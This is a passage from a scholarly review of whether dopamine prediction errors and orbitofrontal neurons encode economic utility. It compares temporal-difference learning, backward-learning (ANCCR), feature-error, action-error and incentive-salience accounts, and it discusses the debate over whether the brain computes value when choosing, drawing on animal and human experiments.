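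Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests to separate this theory from temporal-difference learning. In the first, mice that had never tasted sucrose received drops of it at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. Under temporal-difference learning, the dopamine response should be largest at first and shrink a little as the mice come to expect sucrose in that place. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they had not been slow to discover that they liked it. Responses were also larger after longer waits, whereas the prediction error should be larger when a reward comes sooner than expected.

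In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a cue and sucrose from 3 to 9 seconds. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, this should cut the cue's value from 0.73 to 0.39. The mice learned to lick later, but the dopamine response to the cue did not shrink significantly. It also remained positive after the researchers stopped giving sucrose and the mice stopped licking.

These results are a serious problem for simple temporal-difference models. An essay in The Transmitter replies that temporal-difference learning is a broad class of models and that the tests covered only simple ones. A temporal-difference model's predictions depend on how it divides time into states, particularly during the wait between trials.

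Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, tested ANCCR with extra rewards. They trained 29 mice on an odour that was followed by water 75 per cent of the time, with no water on other trials. One group then received extra water without warning, while another received the same extra water after a different odour. In both groups, the chance of water without the first odour rose from 0 to 50 per cent, and the first odour preceded only half of the rewards. The two groups therefore had the same contingency by both the usual forward measure and a simple backward one.

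Licking and dopamine responses to the first odour fell when the extra water came without warning, but not when another odour signalled it. Qian and colleagues explain this with the temporal-difference error at the odour, γ·V(after) − V(before). Unannounced water raises the value of the time before the odour, so the odour is less of an improvement. In their best model, announced water does not have this effect. A temporal-difference model with no states between trials wrongly predicted no change in either group, and one that divided the wait into many small steps wrongly predicted a fall in both. The researchers therefore had to find a suitable set of states, although artificial neural networks trained on the same task developed a similar representation on their own.

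Supporters of backward learning can answer that mice generalise between odours that precede the same reward, as *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* suggests. If every drop still follows some odour, the mice keep a general link between odours and water, which preserves the link between the first odour and water. Researchers could test this by signalling the extra water with a cue that the mice would be unlikely to confuse with an odour, such as a vibration. If generalisation had preserved the link, the response to the first odour should now fall.

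New evidence on the speed of learning also supports the backward theory. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* finds that animals learn proportionally more from each reward when rewards are further apart. Over a fixed period, total learning was the same despite a twentyfold difference in the number of experiences. Standard temporal-difference models do not predict this, though one could add a learning rate that depends on the time between rewards.

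Under ANCCR, dopamine would no longer signal the difference between utility received and utility expected, which is how the marginal-utility experiment connected the two theories. A utility scale could still enter through the response to an unpredicted reward, which settles near the reward's "incentive value". Jeong and colleagues simulate many classic dopamine findings, including effects of reward size and probability, but not that experiment. Simulating it would be a useful test, because its three gambles have equal odds and equal differences in volume.

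### Errors about what happens

Melissa Sharpe and colleagues (2017) tested whether dopamine can teach an association that involves no reward. They taught rats that one neutral cue led to another, then presented a third cue together with the first, again followed by the second. The first cue should have blocked learning about the third, but stimulating dopamine neurons when the second cue appeared restored that learning. The researchers paired the second cue with food only after this training. The third cue then made the rats look for food, although food had never followed it. The rats must have learned that the second cue followed the third, because there was no food value to learn when the neurons were stimulated.

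The stimulation might still have given the third cue some value of its own. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) addresses this possibility with three further experiments, with and without reward. In each, the cues before the stimulation did not acquire value, but the rats associated them with the events that followed. The laser in the experiment by Steinberg and colleagues may therefore have taught rats that sucrose follows the lamp without making the lamp valuable in itself.

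Recordings also suggest that dopamine neurons signal more than errors in value. Yuji Takahashi and colleagues (2017) trained rats to expect chocolate or vanilla milk, which they liked equally, and then swapped the flavours. Dopamine neurons responded to the unexpected flavour even though its value was the same. A general signal of surprise could also explain this response. But a later study by Thomas Stalnaker and colleagues found that the pattern of activity across many dopamine neurons carried information about which flavour was involved, which a single signal of surprise would not.

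One way to accommodate these results is to give the learner a separate error for each feature of the world. Matthew Gardner and colleagues proposed a generalised prediction error of this kind in 2018. If *f* is the amount of a feature present now, such as chocolate, and *M* is the learner's prediction of how much is to come, the error is:

δ(feature) = f + γ·M(next) − M(now)

A feature prediction error has the same form as the reward prediction error, with a feature in place of reward. When vanilla replaces chocolate, the error is +1 for vanilla and −1 for chocolate. The learner calculates value only when needed, by multiplying each feature's prediction by the feature's current worth and adding the results. For a rat that likes the flavours equally, the swap produces two feature errors and no value error.

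This theory applies utility at the moment of choice rather than in the teaching signal. That makes it an attractive explanation of how an animal adjusts when it becomes full, because the predictions can stay the same while their weights change. But a curved utility can't be calculated from a prediction of the average number of drops alone, so the learner would need separate features for different amounts, much like the distributions in the previous theories.

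Lak and colleagues found that dopamine responses in monkeys followed a single scale across juices and foods, which counts against the idea that all dopamine neurons carry feature errors. Value errors and feature errors may both be signaled. A good test would record neurons while swapping rewards of equal utility and while changing utility without changing the kind of reward. Neurons that signal value errors should respond only to the change in utility.

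### Errors about actions

Dopamine neurons are also more varied than a single broadcast signal would suggest. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, neurons that project to different regions differ in the genes they express and in their activity, and many show nothing like a reward prediction error. Neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens match that error most clearly. Even in the ventral tegmental area, the activity of some cells varies with movement or the history of recent rewards during complex tasks. One response is to propose that different neurons compute errors from different features or for different value functions.

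Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) describe a dopamine error for actions in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Their mice learned to go left or right depending on a sound. Dopamine activity there accompanied movement and behaved like an *action prediction error*, which in its simplest form is:

δ(action) = 1 − P(action | situation)

If a mouse goes left half the time when it hears a low sound, the error each time it goes left is 0.5. Once it goes left 95 per cent of the time, the error is 0.05. Learning from this error makes the mouse more likely to repeat what it has done before in that situation, whether or not the action led to a reward.

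Greenstreet and colleagues found that manipulating this signal affected learning as a value-free teaching signal should. Their modelling also showed that action errors alone cannot teach an animal to seek reward, because they strengthen bad actions as readily as good ones. A reward prediction error must first guide the animal to the right action, and the action error then stabilizes the association.

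On this account, one dopamine signal carries utility and another does not. This also complicates the division between goal-directed and habitual valuation, because a habit learned this way has no stored value. An economist watching the mouse would infer that it preferred going left, when it was only repeating its past choices. To distinguish preference from repetition, researchers could reward both actions equally after training. A value learner should gradually become indifferent, while a learner that relies on action errors should keep favoring the action it was trained on.

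### Dopamine as a learning rate

Dopamine might also control how much an animal learns from an experience without determining what it learns. Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman (2023) base this argument on the face and body movements of inexperienced mice as they learned that a sound preceded water. They distinguish learning values from learning a *policy*, a direct rule for what to do in each situation. The size of a mouse's early dopamine responses to water was related to how its behaviour developed, but not to how an apparent value signal developed in response to the sound. When the researchers stimulated or suppressed dopamine by realistic amounts, a model that used dopamine to set the learning rate for a policy predicted several effects that value learning did not.

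A simple learner illustrates the difference. Its response strength starts at 0 and moves towards a target of 1, reaching 0.65 after ten trials with a learning rate of 0.1. If extra dopamine doubles the rate, the learner reaches 0.89 after ten trials but still levels off at 1. If extra dopamine instead adds 0.5 to each error, the learner levels off at 1.5. Training animals until they stop improving and comparing where they level off would therefore help to distinguish between the accounts.

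The simplest version of this idea does not easily explain the restored learning in blocking. If the sound fully predicts the sucrose, the value error is zero, so a faster learning rate produces no learning. A policy learner can avoid this problem because its errors concern performance, which may still have room to improve.

If dopamine sets only the learning rate, its responses could follow the utility curve without teaching the animal any utilities. A reward with more utility would make the animal learn faster, but would not necessarily give the cue a higher final value. The curve in the neurons' responses would then describe how strongly a reward promotes learning.

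### Wanting and liking

The psychologist Kent Berridge has long argued that dopamine makes rewards and their cues attractive, a property he calls *incentive salience* or "wanting". He distinguishes this from "liking", the pleasure of the reward. Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains and found that the rats still made normal facial expressions of pleasure when they tasted sugar. But such rats do not seek food, and will starve unless someone feeds them.

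Smaller reductions in dopamine transmission affect effort. *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, a review, reports that rats with impaired dopamine transmission tend to stop pressing a lever for food they prefer and instead eat freely available chow. They can still tell the rewards apart, and their basic appetite for food is intact. This fits a loss of wanting, but it would also fit effort counting more heavily against a reward.

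Wanting can change faster than ordinary learning allows. In an experiment that Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, rats learned to turn away from a lever whose appearance preceded a squirt of extremely salty liquid. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed the salt. A value stored from past experience would have kept them away. A goal-directed system that calculated the salt's current value could have led them to approach.

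Dopamine release can change in a similar way. Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016), in *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, let rats fill up on either food or sucrose before choosing between them. Dopamine release fell for the reward the rats had just eaten, and it rose for sucrose after they had filled up on food. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, found that filling rats up reduced dopamine release to a food cue before the rats had experienced the cue with the now less desirable food. These results contradict the idea that the signal is purely cached but support a link between dopamine and subjective value, which also changes with appetite.

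The theory mainly challenges the claim that dopamine acts only through learning. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* uses the experiment by Qian and colleagues to argue that the brief dopamine response to a cue helps cause the licking that follows. The response could be a prediction error and still have this immediate effect, so the two theories are partly compatible.

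Economists infer utility from what people choose, which is closer to wanting than to liking. Incentive salience therefore keeps dopamine's connection with utility in this modern sense but weakens its connection with utility as pleasure. More dopamine does not simply mean more demand for a reward, however. *Increased elasticity of sucrose demand during hyperdopaminergic states in rats* reports that raising dopamine made rats' demand more elastic, meaning their consumption was more sensitive to price. If dopamine only increased how much the rats wanted sucrose, one would expect them to keep consuming it as the price rose.

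### Hidden states and missed winnings

In other cases, researchers can keep the prediction error but change how the prediction is made. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* reports an experiment in which mice had two ports, one that gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and one that never did. The ports swapped roles without warning after 7 to 23 rewards. When a port fails to give a reward, an ordinary learner lowers only that port's value, whereas a mouse that understands the task should also raise its estimate of the other port.

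Suppose the mouse is 90 per cent sure that the left port is the good one. It tries left and gets nothing, which happens 25 per cent of the time if left is good and always if right is good. Ignoring the chance of a swap in between, its new belief is:

P(left is good) = 0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.69

After a second failure, the belief falls to 0.36 and the mouse should switch. The five mice in the study took about 2.4 trials to switch after the ports swapped. A model that updated the unchosen port without tracking beliefs also explained their choices much better than a standard learner, though not as well as the belief models.

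These findings are compatible with the link to utility. Beliefs change the expected reward, but that reward can still be measured in utility. Expected utility theory requires probabilities, which a belief about a hidden state provides.

Kenneth Kishida and colleagues (2016) found signs that dopamine reflects how much people care about what an unchosen option would have paid, which is different from learning about that option. They measured dopamine in the striatum of 17 people with Parkinson's disease who played an investment game while having electrodes implanted in their brains. When patients had bet heavily, dopamine rose after good market news, as the standard theory predicts. When they had bet little, it fell after good news.

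Kishida and colleagues explain this as a mixture of the actual prediction error and a counterfactual one, which reflects how much better or worse things could have gone. In a simplified version, if someone bets a fraction *b* of their money and the market does better than expected by *x*, they gain an extra *bx* and miss out on (1 − *b*)*x*. Subtracting one from the other gives:

signal = bx − (1 − b)x = (2b − 1)x

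The signal is 0.8*x* for a bet of 90 per cent and −0.8*x* for a bet of 10 per cent. With the smaller bet, a rise in the market is therefore disappointing, while a fall produces a positive signal that resembles relief.

This result contradicts an account in which dopamine depends only on the money received and the money expected. It may still be compatible with utility, since in economists' theories of regret the utility of an outcome depends on the alternatives. The patients had a disease that destroys dopamine neurons, so the result needs support from other groups. A cleaner test would hold the bet and the winnings constant and change only whether people find out what another bet would have paid.

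### Adding dopamine to a gamble

Several of these accounts make different predictions about the effect of stimulating dopamine neurons during the kind of choices economists use to measure utility. Suppose a monkey with a known utility curve repeatedly sees a picture that predicts a certain amount of juice, and a laser stimulates its dopamine neurons whenever the juice arrives. After long training, researchers measure how much juice the monkey considers as good as the picture.

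If the laser adds a fixed utility prediction error, the picture should gain the same amount of utility wherever the juice lies on the utility curve. On the day described earlier, half of the monkey's utility scale covered the first 0.66 ml above the minimum, and the other half covered the last 0.44 ml. An extra 0.1 of utility would be worth about 0.13 ml of juice on average in the lower half and 0.09 ml in the upper half. If dopamine errors are in units of volume, the gain in millilitres should be the same everywhere. If the laser only speeds up learning, the gain should disappear once the monkey has learned both options thoroughly. If the laser only helps the monkey learn which event follows the picture, there should be no gain.

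The monkeys' preference for the picture with added stimulation is evidence against the last possibility. But this preference developed over just 20 to 25 repetitions, so it could reflect faster learning about one picture than the other. To test for wanting, the researchers could move the laser pulse to when the picture appears. If the stimulation directly affects wanting, it should change the monkey's choice on that same trial, before the monkey has received any juice to learn from.

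## Do cortical neurons encode economic value, or could choice do without it?

Dopamine responses may help an animal learn what things are worth, but the animal still has to choose between options. The usual view is that neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex represent each option's current value on a single scale, and that the brain compares these values. If so, utility has a counterpart in the brain during choice as well as during learning. Critics reply that an animal could choose consistently without computing value, in which case utility may be only a summary of its choices.

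### Trading one juice for another

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published the most influential evidence for value neurons. Their monkeys chose between two juices, A and B, in amounts that varied from trial to trial. A monkey that prefers A when the amounts are equal will switch to B if the offer of B is large enough. If it is indifferent between one drop of A and three drops of B, a drop of A is worth three of B to that monkey in that session.

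Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups of neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex. *Offer value* cells follow the value of one of the juices on offer, whichever juice the monkey chooses. *Chosen value* cells follow the value of the option it chooses. *Chosen juice* cells indicate which juice it chooses, but not how much of it. The table shows how these quantities differ, with all values in drops of B.

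| Offer | Choice | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value | Chosen juice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | A |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | B |
| 3 drops of A or 6 of B | A | 9 | 6 | 9 | A |

A chosen value cell should respond equally to two drops of juice A and six drops of juice B if the animal values them equally, although they taste different and one offer contains three times as much liquid. A chooser would need offer values to make a comparison, and the results of that comparison are the chosen juice and its value. Padoa-Schioppa's group therefore thinks that the comparison takes place in the orbitofrontal cortex.

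### Disturbing the comparison

Recordings alone do not establish that monkeys use these signals. In an experiment published in 2020, Padoa-Schioppa's group showed monkeys two offers in sequence and passed an electric current through the orbitofrontal cortex during one of them. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, report that currents of 25 microamperes or more biased the monkeys' choices, and attribute the bias to changes in the firing of offer value cells. A current of 125 microamperes during the second offer also made choices less consistent. It may have disturbed the comparison, which a monkey can make only after seeing both offers. But such a strong current can also disrupt other areas by affecting nearby nerve fibres.

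Ballesta and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 microamperes. They described the choices in each session with a curve, given here without its term for a bias towards the first or second offer:

P(choose B) = Φ(η·ln[(q_B/q_A)/ρ])

The amounts on offer are q_A and q_B, ρ is the number of drops of B that are worth one drop of A, and η is the steepness of the curve. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. If ρ is 3 and η is 4, the monkey chooses five drops of B over one drop of A 98 per cent of the time, and two drops of B only 5 per cent of the time. If η falls to 2, it does so 85 and 21 per cent of the time. The monkey still values one drop of A as much as three drops of B, but it chooses the less valuable option more often.

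The weak current flattened the curve when applied during the second offer (42 sessions) but not during the first (49 sessions), and it barely changed ρ. The monkeys responded as quickly as before and made no more errors in carrying out the task. They also didn't resort to favouring one side or repeating their last choice. If the current had simply made valuation less precise, it should have flattened the curve during either offer, because the monkey has to value both.

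This is good evidence that the region contributes to choice, although the current might have disturbed the monkey's memory of the first offer instead of the comparison. The experiment also does not show whether the monkey was comparing two values or the types and amounts of juice.

### Neurons and economic axioms

If a neuron represents value, its responses should reflect the same trade-offs as the animal's choices. In 2019 Alexandre Pastor-Bernier, Arkadiusz Stasiak and Wolfram Schultz tested this using bundles that each contained two rewards. Economists draw an *indifference curve* through all the bundles that a chooser finds equally good. If a monkey finds 0.2 ml of one juice with 0.5 ml of another as good as 0.4 ml of the first with 0.2 ml of the second, a value neuron should respond equally to both bundles and differently to a bundle on a higher curve. The researchers found signals in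 the orbitofrontal cortex that followed this pattern, as revealed preference theory requires of a single measure of value.

*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* describes a related test in the amygdala, which is connected to the orbitofrontal cortex. The axiom requires that, for any option ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is equally good. In this test the middle option was a sure amount of juice, and the gamble paid either a larger amount or 0.05 ml. The two monkeys generally liked risk. Suppose one of them finds a 40 per cent chance of 0.6 ml, with 0.05 ml otherwise, as good as a sure 0.3 ml. The gamble pays only 0.27 ml on average, so a neuron that represents average volume should respond less to the gamble than to the sure amount, while one that represents subjective value should respond equally to both.

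The researchers first recorded 156 neurons while one picture signalled the probability of juice and the next signalled its amount, with no choice to make. They classified 27 neurons as responding to probability, 39 to amount and only 10 to both. On average, responses to a gamble were lower than responses to the sure amount if the monkey preferred the sure amount, higher if it preferred the gamble, and similar if it was indifferent. But this analysis compared standardized responses to probability in one group of cells with standardized responses to amount in another, so it is weak evidence that any single cell combines the two.

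The same monkeys provided better evidence in a choice task. Of 233 neurons, 28 responded to both probability and amount when the first option appeared. For each of these neurons, the researchers estimated the probability at which it responded equally to two options, and compared this with the probability at which the monkey chose them equally often. The two probabilities were significantly correlated in 16 of the 28 neurons. The average difference between them was less than 0.01, but the standard deviation was 0.29, so the estimate from a neuron was often far from the monkey's.

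Any neuron whose response rises steadily with both probability and amount could satisfy the continuity axiom, so the evidence for subjective value comes mainly from the match between neural responses and each monkey's preferences. Continuity is also a modest requirement that prospect theory meets. A signal of *expected utility* would also have to satisfy the independence axiom, which this experiment did not test.

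### Choosing with the region switched off

In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues adapted the juice task for six rats, which touched a screen to choose between different numbers of flavoured food pellets. On half the trials, a laser silenced neurons in the medial orbitofrontal cortex from before the offers appeared until the rat chose. If this region computes how much a rat prefers one flavour to another, silencing it should make the rat treat the pellets more alike.

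That did not happen. Across 50 sessions, a pellet of the preferred flavour was worth an average of 1.65 of the other, whether the laser was on or off. The experiment was precise enough to detect a change of about a tenth. The choice curves were no flatter with the laser on, and preferences stayed transitive. Transitivity means that if a banana pellet is worth 2 bacon pellets and a bacon pellet is worth 1.5 grain pellets, a banana pellet should be worth 3 grain pellets. The laser did affect the region, because the same rats gave up sooner on a task in which each further pellet required more lever presses.

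In 2017 the same group had silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, also without affecting economic choice. Silencing it did stop rats from adjusting their responses to a cue after the researchers devalued the food that the cue predicted. So the rats seemed to need the region to work out a food's current value, but not to choose between familiar foods. Gardner and colleagues suggest that several circuits, including those for habits, can each support economic choice.

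Heavy training may explain why the rats managed without the region. Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, trained rats on one picture at a time and showed them pairs only during the tests. The pictures predicted different amounts of blackcurrant or lemon-flavoured water. Inhibiting the ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex in 12 rats made them choose the larger reward less often. Their flavour preferences on these trials were also unrelated to their preferences on normal trials.

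When the same rats saw only one picture and had no choice to make, they still responded faster if it predicted a larger reward. They could therefore recall a picture's value with the region silenced, but had trouble using it to choose. Gore and colleagues and Gardner's group silenced different parts of the orbitofrontal cortex, so training may not be the only reason their results differ.

### A map of the task

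Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) offer another explanation of when animals need the orbitofrontal cortex. In *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, they argue that it represents the structure of a task, meaning which situation the animal is in and what is likely to happen next. An animal can use such a map to predict value as well as other things.

In one of their experiments, rats alternated between two sequences of odours that began and ended differently but had the same odours in the middle. Rewards were available at the same positions in both. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded differently to the two sequences even at positions where both the odour and the value were identical. Value cannot explain that difference, but a map would have to include it for the rat to know which odour will come next.

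The map account also predicts which choices should be impaired when researchers silence the region. In the pellet task, silencing it left established choices intact but disrupted the usual effect of feeding rats one of the foods beforehand. With the region silenced, rats also took longer to reach a stable preference between pellets they had never seen offered together. This agrees with the results of Gore and colleagues, whose rats had to choose between pictures they had seen only one at a time before.

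Barack (2025), in *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, finds evidence from brain damage against both theories. Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage can learn which objects bring food as well as other monkeys can, which is surprising if the region stores or computes value. Monkeys with extensive damage there also did as well as others in a task that required a mental map. To earn rewards, they had to choose an image from one group four times in a row and then an image from a second group. Nothing on the screen showed their place in the sequence, so they must have kept track of it without the region.

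Padoa-Schioppa has answered some of the evidence against the value theory by separating value for choice from value for learning. Barack quotes his view that, in principle, the two "have nothing to do with one another", because monkeys in the juice task are no longer learning. This is a reasonable defence of the value theory, but it creates a problem for anyone who hopes to unify utility with learned value. If the two are unrelated, the cells in the juice task could represent utility perfectly without providing evidence that reinforcement learning describes the same quantity.

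### The argument against value

In 2021 Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, questioned whether the brain normally computes value at all. By value they mean a single number for the worth of an item, on a scale that also covers food, water, free time and everything else a person might want. They point out that this is closer to reward in reinforcement learning than to learned value. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

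1. Researchers can infer value only from choices.
2. Anything that influences choice will therefore correlate with value.
3. Animals can choose without computing value.
4. So a neuron whose firing correlates with value may not encode it.

Economists have long accepted something like the first premise. Milton Friedman compared people to an expert billiards player, who makes shots *as if* using geometry but need not know any. Different ways of measuring value also give inconsistent results. People may also choose an option more often just because a researcher has drawn their attention to it. If we describe this as attention raising the option's value, and treat every other change in choice the same way, then value no longer explains anything beyond the choices themselves.

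The second premise covers attention, arousal, surprise, planned movements and the identity of the reward. Identity is a particular problem in experiments with few rewards. Suppose neurons respond to three rewards with strengths unrelated to value. Two of the six possible orders of strength run from best to worst or from worst to best, so a third of the neurons would seem to follow value. With four rewards, one in 12 would. The juice task is less vulnerable to this objection because it uses many combinations of amounts, but attention and arousal remain possible explanations.

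Some neurons also respond differently to the same reward depending on the alternative. In an early study by Léon Tremblay and Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv see this as a signal of preference, which results from comparing the options and so cannot be an input to that comparison. Others attribute it to neurons adjusting to the range of rewards on offer.

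### Choosing without values

For the third premise, Hayden and Niv describe two ways of choosing without values. The simpler one is to compare options one attribute at a time. Under the *priority heuristic*, a person choosing between gambles first compares their worst outcomes, and takes the gamble with the better worst outcome if the difference is at least a tenth of the largest prize. Otherwise, the person compares the chances of the worst outcomes, and takes the gamble with the lower chance if the difference is at least 10 percentage points. If neither test decides, the person takes the gamble with the bigger prize.

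This rule reproduces the choices that Kahneman and Tversky reported. When the options are 3,000 for sure or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, the worst outcomes are 3,000 and nothing, so the person takes the sure amount. When the options are a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 or a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, the worst outcome of each is nothing, with chances of 75 and 80 per cent. That difference is too small to decide the choice, so the person takes the chance of 4,000. Together the two choices violate the independence axiom, although the person has only compared money with money and chances with chances.

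This heuristic would have led the monkeys in the amygdala experiment to refuse every gamble, because the sure amount was always much better than the token 0.05 ml. Instead, they switched gradually from the sure amount to the gamble as its probability rose. Such gradual trade-offs are easier to explain if the animal combines probability and amount into one number.

The other way to choose is to learn directly what to do. In an *actor-critic* model, a critic learns the value of each situation and uses it to compute prediction errors. An actor strengthens actions followed by positive errors and weakens those followed by negative errors. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always presses the third lever. This earns as much juice as possible, but the strengths don't show that the fourth lever is just as good as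 the third, or that the second is twice as good as the first.

Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Jian Li and Nathaniel Daw in which people chose between two options and then saw what each would have paid. Their choices and the error signals in their brains suggested that this feedback made them favor one option more and the other less, as if they were learning which to prefer instead of tracking what each was worth.

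But an actor trained only on particular choices would struggle with new ones. Gore's rats usually chose the larger reward when shown new pairs of familiar pictures, so they must have used something they had learned about each picture separately. That could have been the picture's value or just the amount of liquid.

Direct learning still requires a common scale for rewards. The critic needs a number for every reward to compare, for example, a pellet with the expected water. Hayden and Niv accept that reinforcement learning assumes such a scale, but not that the scale must meet economic standards of consistency. A brain that learns this way could encode utility in its dopamine responses, as the marginal-utility experiment suggests, without computing the utility of each option when it chooses.

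### Goods without a common currency

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that there is no universal scale of value. They imagine a university committee choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index of 62, a measure based on how often others cite a researcher's work, and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The committee can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers. But according to Walasek and Brown, nothing determines whether the first candidate's 22-point lead in h-index outweighs the second's 3-point lead in teaching.

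The committee could instead count how many standards each candidate wins on. With three candidates and three standards, this can produce a cycle:

| | Research | Teaching | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Ann | Ben | Cat |
| Middle | Ben | Cat | Ann |
| Worst | Cat | Ann | Ben |

Suppose someone prefers whichever of two people is better on more criteria. Ann beats Ben on research and administration, Ben beats Cat on research and teaching, and Cat beats Ann on teaching and administration. No utility function fits these choices, because they violate transitivity. Walasek and Brown think this kind of comparison by rank explains many inconsistencies in people's choices. They also cite evidence that the amount people will pay to avoid pain depends strongly on how much money they have available, which would be odd if pain and money had fixed places on one scale.

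Walasek and Brown's argument concerns everyday choices between things with several attributes, and they set gambles aside. A monkey could therefore have a consistent utility for juice without contradicting them, since more juice serves the same need. Evidence from choices between goods that serve different needs is more relevant. In brain scans, activity in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the adjoining orbitofrontal cortex has tracked the rate at which people trade money for a look at attractive faces. Walasek and Brown reply that such findings do not require a common currency. Lak and colleagues found that dopamine responses followed a single scale for juice and food, but in only 20 neurons.

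Information differs even more from other kinds of reward. The Transmitter's *Wouldn't you like to know?* (2026) reports that mice seek information for its own sake, and that their brains seem to represent this desire separately from the desire for a payout. One would expect this if the brain had no common currency for value. But the brain could also represent the two separately at first and combine them later, so researchers would need to test whether mice trade one for the other at a consistent rate.

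### Building value from attributes

Critics of value theory often point out that some orbitofrontal neurons fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most do neither. *Bridging across functional models* (Pessiglione and Daunizeau, 2021) uses a simulated network to show that this mixture is compatible with a value signal. One layer of the network represents the features of an item, such as its ingredients. A second layer combines these features, and cells elsewhere in the brain can derive the item's value from its activity.

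A group of cells can encode value whether each cell's firing rises or falls with it. Suppose an item has value *v*, and that some cells fire at a rate of 10 + v and others at 20 − v. Subtracting the second rate from the first, adding 10 and halving the result gives *v* exactly. If the region has 52 cells of the first type and 48 of the second, their total activity is 1,480 + 4v. A brain scan, which measures something like this total, would rise slightly with value even though nearly half the cells fire less. When Pessiglione and Daunizeau matched their network to typical scans, the activity of between 50 and 66 per cent of its cells rose with value. In one set of monkey recordings, the figure was 54 per cent.

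The network may also reconcile the value and map theories, since it represents both the features that locate an item in a task and the value that follows from them. Pessiglione and Daunizeau add that people can rate how much they like a single item, which requires more than a ranking of two options. Hayden and Niv can accept this, because they allow that the brain can compute value when it has to, but deny that it routinely does so in order to choose.

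The network shows that a brain region could build value from attributes, but Pessiglione and Daunizeau designed it to do so. Its predictions about damage are more informative. Removing cells from a two-option version made its choices systematically intransitive, and patients with orbitofrontal damage make similar choices. But Gardner's rats stayed transitive when the laser silenced the medial part of the region. If long training kept their choices transitive, silencing the region in rats with little experience of the task should make their choices intransitive.

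### Rewards that do not guide the next choice

A signal about reward can exist without controlling choice, as a study in mice illustrates. Aloor, Gauld and colleagues (2025) trained mice to play Matching Pennies against a computer. On each trial, a mouse licked left or right and could earn a reward if the computer failed to predict its choice. The computer looked for patterns in the mouse's past choices and rewards, so a mouse that kept repeating rewarded choices would soon lose. Against a rational opponent, the best strategy is to choose randomly between the two sides with equal probability.

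*Behavioural and neural mechanisms for stochastic choices in mixed strategy games*, a 2026 preprint by Aloor, Sit and colleagues, reports that mice moved from predictable strategies to nearly optimal random play. While rewards still guided a mouse's choices, the strength of reward signals in its cortex predicted its next choice. During random play, the signals were still strong but no longer predicted the next choice, and the cortex carried less information about earlier rewards. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Keeping your opponent guessing*, which summarises this preprint and a companion, adds that dopamine tracked outcomes and guided learning, while norepinephrine, another chemical messenger, reflected information over longer periods.

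These results support Hayden and Niv's warning against assuming that a reward signal drives choice whenever it is present. They are not strong evidence against the idea that the brain computes value. Against a perfect opponent, left and right are equally valuable, so a mouse that computed their values correctly would also ignore the latest reward. But equal values alone do not determine how often it should choose each side, so direct learning of actions more naturally explains why it chooses each side half the time. The experiment is also a limited test of value coding because it imaged the upper surface of the cortex, which does not include the orbitofrontal cortex, and the signals concerned rewards already received rather than options on offer.

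### Findings that would favour each side

Hayden and Niv propose a test based on addition. A monkey learns that one picture predicts 0.1 ml of juice and another predicts 0.2 ml, then sees two of the 0.1 ml pictures together for the first time. If its neurons respond as they do to the 0.2 ml picture, they are unlikely to be signalling the identity of each picture. Hayden and Niv knew of no such experiment in 2021. The experiment with bundles tested whether equally good bundles produced equal responses, not whether the responses to their parts add up.

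A neuron that represented volume would pass this test too, so a better version would mix two juices. Researchers would record the neuron's response the first time the monkey was offered one drop of A mixed with one drop of B. They would then use the monkey's choices to find how many drops of B alone it considered as good as the mixture. Equal responses to the mixture and to that amount of B would be strong evidence for a common scale. The critics' view would be favoured if the monkey chose consistently between the mixture and B but no neurons anywhere responded equally to the matched amounts.

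Hayden and Niv also suggest changing what people choose without changing what it is worth, for example by drawing attention to one option. A neuron that encodes value should respond as before. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change in such experiments, and they count this against the value theory. But an economist who defines utility by choice would say that the option's utility had changed too. The test is decisive only if researchers can measure worth independently of choice. An animal's bodily needs might provide such a measure, along the lines of Keramati and Gutkin's theory of reward.

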